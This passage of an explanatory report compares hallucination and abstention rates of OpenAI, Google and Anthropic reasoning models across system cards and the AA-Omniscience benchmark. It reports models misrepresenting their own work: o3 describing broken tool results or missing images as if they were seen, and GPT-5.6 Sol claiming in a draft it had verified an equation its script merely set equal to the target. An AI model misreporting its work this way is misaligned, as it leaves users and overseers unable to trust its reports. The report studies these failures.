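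Yu and colleagues' rewards address this by making the answer depend on the written reasoning. But neither measure checks whether that reasoning is true, so reasoning that clearly subtracts one wrong date from another can score well on both. A developer who used these rewards without checking facts could make false steps more harmful to the answer than before.

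## Error rates of released reasoning models

Most of the experiments so far used small open models and published rewards. Companies reveal much less about how they train the models most people use, but they publish error rates. These rates show whether fabrication fell from one release to the next, although the releases differ in much more than the reward.

### o3's extra answers on PersonQA

PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test of questions about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the two models in April, gives PersonQA hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train all three models to reason.

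OpenAI most likely divides PersonQA accuracy and hallucination rates by all questions, which would make the remainder the questions the model didn't answer. Its description says that PersonQA measures accuracy on attempted answers, but if both rates were divided by attempts, they would add up to 100%, and o1's add up to only 63%. The sum also never exceeds 100% for any model in this system card or the one for GPT-5. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions.

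| Model | PersonQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 / 16 / 37 | 47 / 44 / 9 |
| o3 | 59 / 33 / 8 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| o4-mini | 36 / 48 / 16 | 20 / 79 / 1 |

OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones. It said the cause needs more research. Per 100 PersonQA questions, o3 left 29 fewer unanswered than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. o3 could have kept all of o1's answers and got about 41% of the 29 additional questions right, in which case it would be no worse on the questions o1 answered. The extra answers are worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

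OpenAI called the effect minor on SimpleQA, but wrong answers increased more relative to right ones there, with 7 more wrong answers and 2 more right ones. o4-mini gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than o1 on both tests, which OpenAI expected because smaller models know less.

A right-or-wrong reward would produce this kind of shift toward guessing, but OpenAI has not published o3's rewards. The news article *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) gives PersonQA hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model. o1's rate was lower than both and o3's was higher, so reinforcement learning on reasoning text evidently doesn't always push the rate in the same direction. However, the article does not give the accuracy of GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, so o1's rate may be lower only because it declined more questions.

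The same article cites a test of made-up content in summaries of about 1,000 documents. The reasoning model o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 0.8%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4o and 1.2% for GPT-4.5. Models don't need to recall facts to write a summary, because the facts are in the document.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found the rise from o1 to o3 interesting but doubted that it justified dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

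### GPT-5 on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, in which the models could browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, checked the responses for factual errors. GPT-5 combines a fast model, gpt-5-main, with a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The table gives OpenAI's results. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that the error rate covers all claims together.

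| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking (reasoning) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims per response than o3, but only 6% fewer correct ones. Thinner answers therefore explain very little of the improvement. gpt-5-main lost more detail, with 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o.

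The reasoning model and the ordinary one had nearly the same error rate in the older generation, but in the newer one the reasoning model's rate was less than half the fast model's. Reasoning alone can't account for that change, since o3 also reasons. OpenAI says it focused on reducing hallucinations in GPT-5's training, both by teaching the models to browse better and by reducing errors when they rely on memory. It does not describe the rewards it used.

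Human reviewers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI found that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. Still, 4.5% is only a rough estimate, because a quarter of the judgments are in dispute. The gap between GPT-5 and o3 is more reliable because the same grader judged both.

A further test shows that search was not the only cause. OpenAI had gpt-5-thinking and o3 write long answers to questions from LongFact and FActScore, with and without browsing. o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them online. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Because o3 also graded its own answers, any bias toward them would have made the gap look smaller.

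The improvement was different on SimpleQA without web access. The table compares each GPT-5 model with its predecessor, and the last column is again the remainder.

| Models compared | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 → gpt-5-thinking | 54% → 55% | 46% → 40% | 0% → 5% |
| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | 24% → 22% | 75% → 26% | 1% → 52% |
| GPT-4o → gpt-5-main | 44% → 46% | 52% → 47% | 4% → 7% |

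The small reasoning model cut its wrong answers by about two thirds, nearly all by abstaining instead. Its abstentions were fairly well targeted, since the share of its attempts that were right rose from 24% to 46%. It also gave fewer wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking, which is much more knowledgeable but still attempted about 95% of the questions. A smaller, less knowledgeable model therefore doesn't have to fabricate more.

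### Training a model to admit failure

OpenAI also gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, search tools returned errors, or the user asked about an image that wasn't there. Earlier models had often made up results in these situations. Shi and colleagues' unanswerable mathematics problems work on the same principle.

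OpenAI measured how often the model misrepresented what it had done or seen. With broken browsing tools, the rate was 11%, compared with 61% for o3. On questions about scientific charts whose images OpenAI had removed, it was 9%, compared with 87% for o3. In coding tasks, it was 17%, compared with 47% for o3.

These tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' broader collection of unanswerable questions, the share on which the model correctly abstained rose only from 44% to 53%. The tendency to admit failure seems to have carried over only partly to other kinds of question. This measure also does not count refusals to answer answerable questions, so some of the increase could come from the model declining more questions of every kind.

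### GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used harder prompts, taken from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often.

The second finding is weaker than it sounds because the test consists of earlier models' mistakes. If two models each got 10% of their claims wrong, but mostly different claims, the second would repeat few of the first one's errors despite being no more accurate. The small drop in errors of all kinds is better evidence of how much Sol improved.

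In August, an updated Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's model for quick replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported that Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than the old model's on three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy prompts, user-flagged failures, and prompts about medicine, law and finance. A cheaper model, Luna, cut errors by over 60% on the medicine, law and finance prompts and by about 30% on the other two sets.

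OpenAI ran that month's safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it offers in ChatGPT. If the hallucination tests used the same setting, this improvement did not depend on long reasoning. The improvement does not conflict with the "slightly fewer" errors of July, because the two comparisons used different versions of Sol, different prompts and different older models.

For July's system card, OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations, with Sol writing the last response in place of GPT-5.5. Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented finished work about 30% less often. OpenAI discusses fabricated facts among the behaviors that increased, but says they were very rare and that its judge model is less precise for this category. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a change as small as 10% could be due to chance.

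OpenAI observed instances of Sol fabricating research results when its own staff used the model for long coding and research tasks. In one case, Sol edited a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when its script had only set the result equal to the known target. A test made up of factual questions would not detect this kind of fabrication.

### How to read an 86% hallucination rate

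Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark compares models from different companies. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Jackson and colleagues give the models no tools or documents, so the benchmark tests only what a model can recall. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%.

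That does not mean that 86% of its answers were false, because this rate divides wrong answers only by the responses that were not correct. If $A$ is accuracy and $H$ is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly is

$$W=H(1-A).$$

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly and about 37% incorrectly (0.86 × 0.43). This matches the index score of 20 that Artificial Analysis gave the model, since the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones (57 − 37). About 6% of the responses were partial answers or abstentions.

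The same arithmetic makes other models comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy comes from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. The two Claude models' shares of wrong answers and hallucination rates are calculated from the accuracy and index scores listed by Artificial Analysis and Jackson and colleagues. Rounding could shift the shares of wrong answers by one point and the hallucination rates by about three.

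| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 23% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 (maximum effort) | 61% | 24% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave far more wrong answers because it seldom declined to answer. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 gave about the same number of wrong answers. Fable 5.1 has the higher hallucination rate because the rate divides wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly, and Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly.

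GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship, had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5.5 in Artificial Analysis's test, at 92%, although it made slightly fewer errors in OpenAI's own test. In *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis found that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, lowered the rate to 51% and raised accuracy by 4 points. For any plausible accuracy, the number of wrong answers about halved. If Sol's accuracy was 58%, for example, wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to 19%. Four points of that drop became right answers, and the rest became partial answers or abstentions. The models mainly differ in how often they guess, and OpenAI has not said what changed in training.

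Scores have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with an index score of 13, mainly because of its accuracy. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44.

### Current scores

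In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Most models score lower on the new version, so its results are not comparable with the older ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score (formerly called the index) of 67. The model therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 57%.

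Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so wrong answers make up less than 4% of their responses, whatever their accuracy. Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly but makes far more mistakes, and it has the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67. Neither Gemini model can therefore score above 64, which, at a hallucination rate of 4%, limits their accuracy to about 65%. At least a third of their responses must be partial answers or abstentions.

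A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, so a low rate alone can mean very little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On the older version, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B, which does not reason before answering, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in an overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a right answer can lower a very accurate model's overall score. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises by 1 point, but its hallucination rate rises to 12/20, or 60%. The gain in accuracy adds 0.10 points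 to the overall score, and the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.14. The net score does not penalize right answers in this way.

### More thinking by the same model

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they think before answering. Comparing settings of the same model keeps the parameters fixed, as when Yao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. The table gives scores from the AA-Omniscience leaderboards. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the index (the net score). A dash marks a figure missing from the leaderboards' lists of top scores.

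| Model | Effort | Right | Wrong | Index or net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | high → extra high | 56% → 57% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | extra high → maximum | 60% → 61% | 25% → 24% | 35 → 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high → maximum | 66% → 67% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (new version) | high → extra high → maximum | 77% → 78% → 79% | 13% → 13% → 12% | 64 → 65 → 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | high → extra high | – | – | 44 → 43 |

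Each increase in effort added about one right answer per hundred questions. Where both figures are available, wrong answers did not increase. GPT-6 Astra's index fell by a point. With 3,000 questions, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance, but accuracy rose in all five steps for which there are figures.

At these settings, longer thinking has little effect on fabrication. However, all of the models were already thinking at length, so the table does not show what happens when a model starts to reason. The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, was many times larger than any of these steps.

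Artificial Analysis tested the Claude Fable models with a fallback model, which for Fable 5 was the older Opus 4.8. Some of the answers credited to Fable may have come from the fallback.

### What else changes between releases

A new release usually changes the training data, model size and post-training together. Artificial Analysis suggests that larger models and more pretraining computation lead to higher accuracy, which would reduce wrong answers even if the reinforcement learning stayed the same. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 specifically to hallucinate less. GPT-5's lower error rate shows that a reasoning model can fabricate much less than o3 did, but learning to reason may not have caused the reduction.

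A model's reported scores can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI reported o3's SimpleQA accuracy as 49% in April 2025 and 54% in August. OpenAI says that figures for models already in use come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. The 5-point difference between o3's two scores is larger than the 1-point gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking in August.

Access to search also changes what a test measures. The ChatGPT figures describe models that can look things up, whereas AA-Omniscience tests memory alone. A model that often guesses without tools may do well when it can check its guesses online. Search may also introduce errors, since a model that declines to answer from memory may still misread a web page. The 4.5% of GPT-5's claims that contained errors therefore can't be compared directly with the 37% of questions that GPT-5.5 answered wrongly,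 and the difference doesn't imply that GPT-5.5 was less reliable.

OpenAI's factuality checks and AA-Omniscience also leave the reasoning text unchecked.

None of these publications gives scores for the same model immediately before and after reinforcement learning on its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and V3 come closer to this comparison, but they also differ in other ways. A company could isolate the effect by saving a version of its model just before this training and testing both versions on the same questions, with search turned off and abstentions reported separately.
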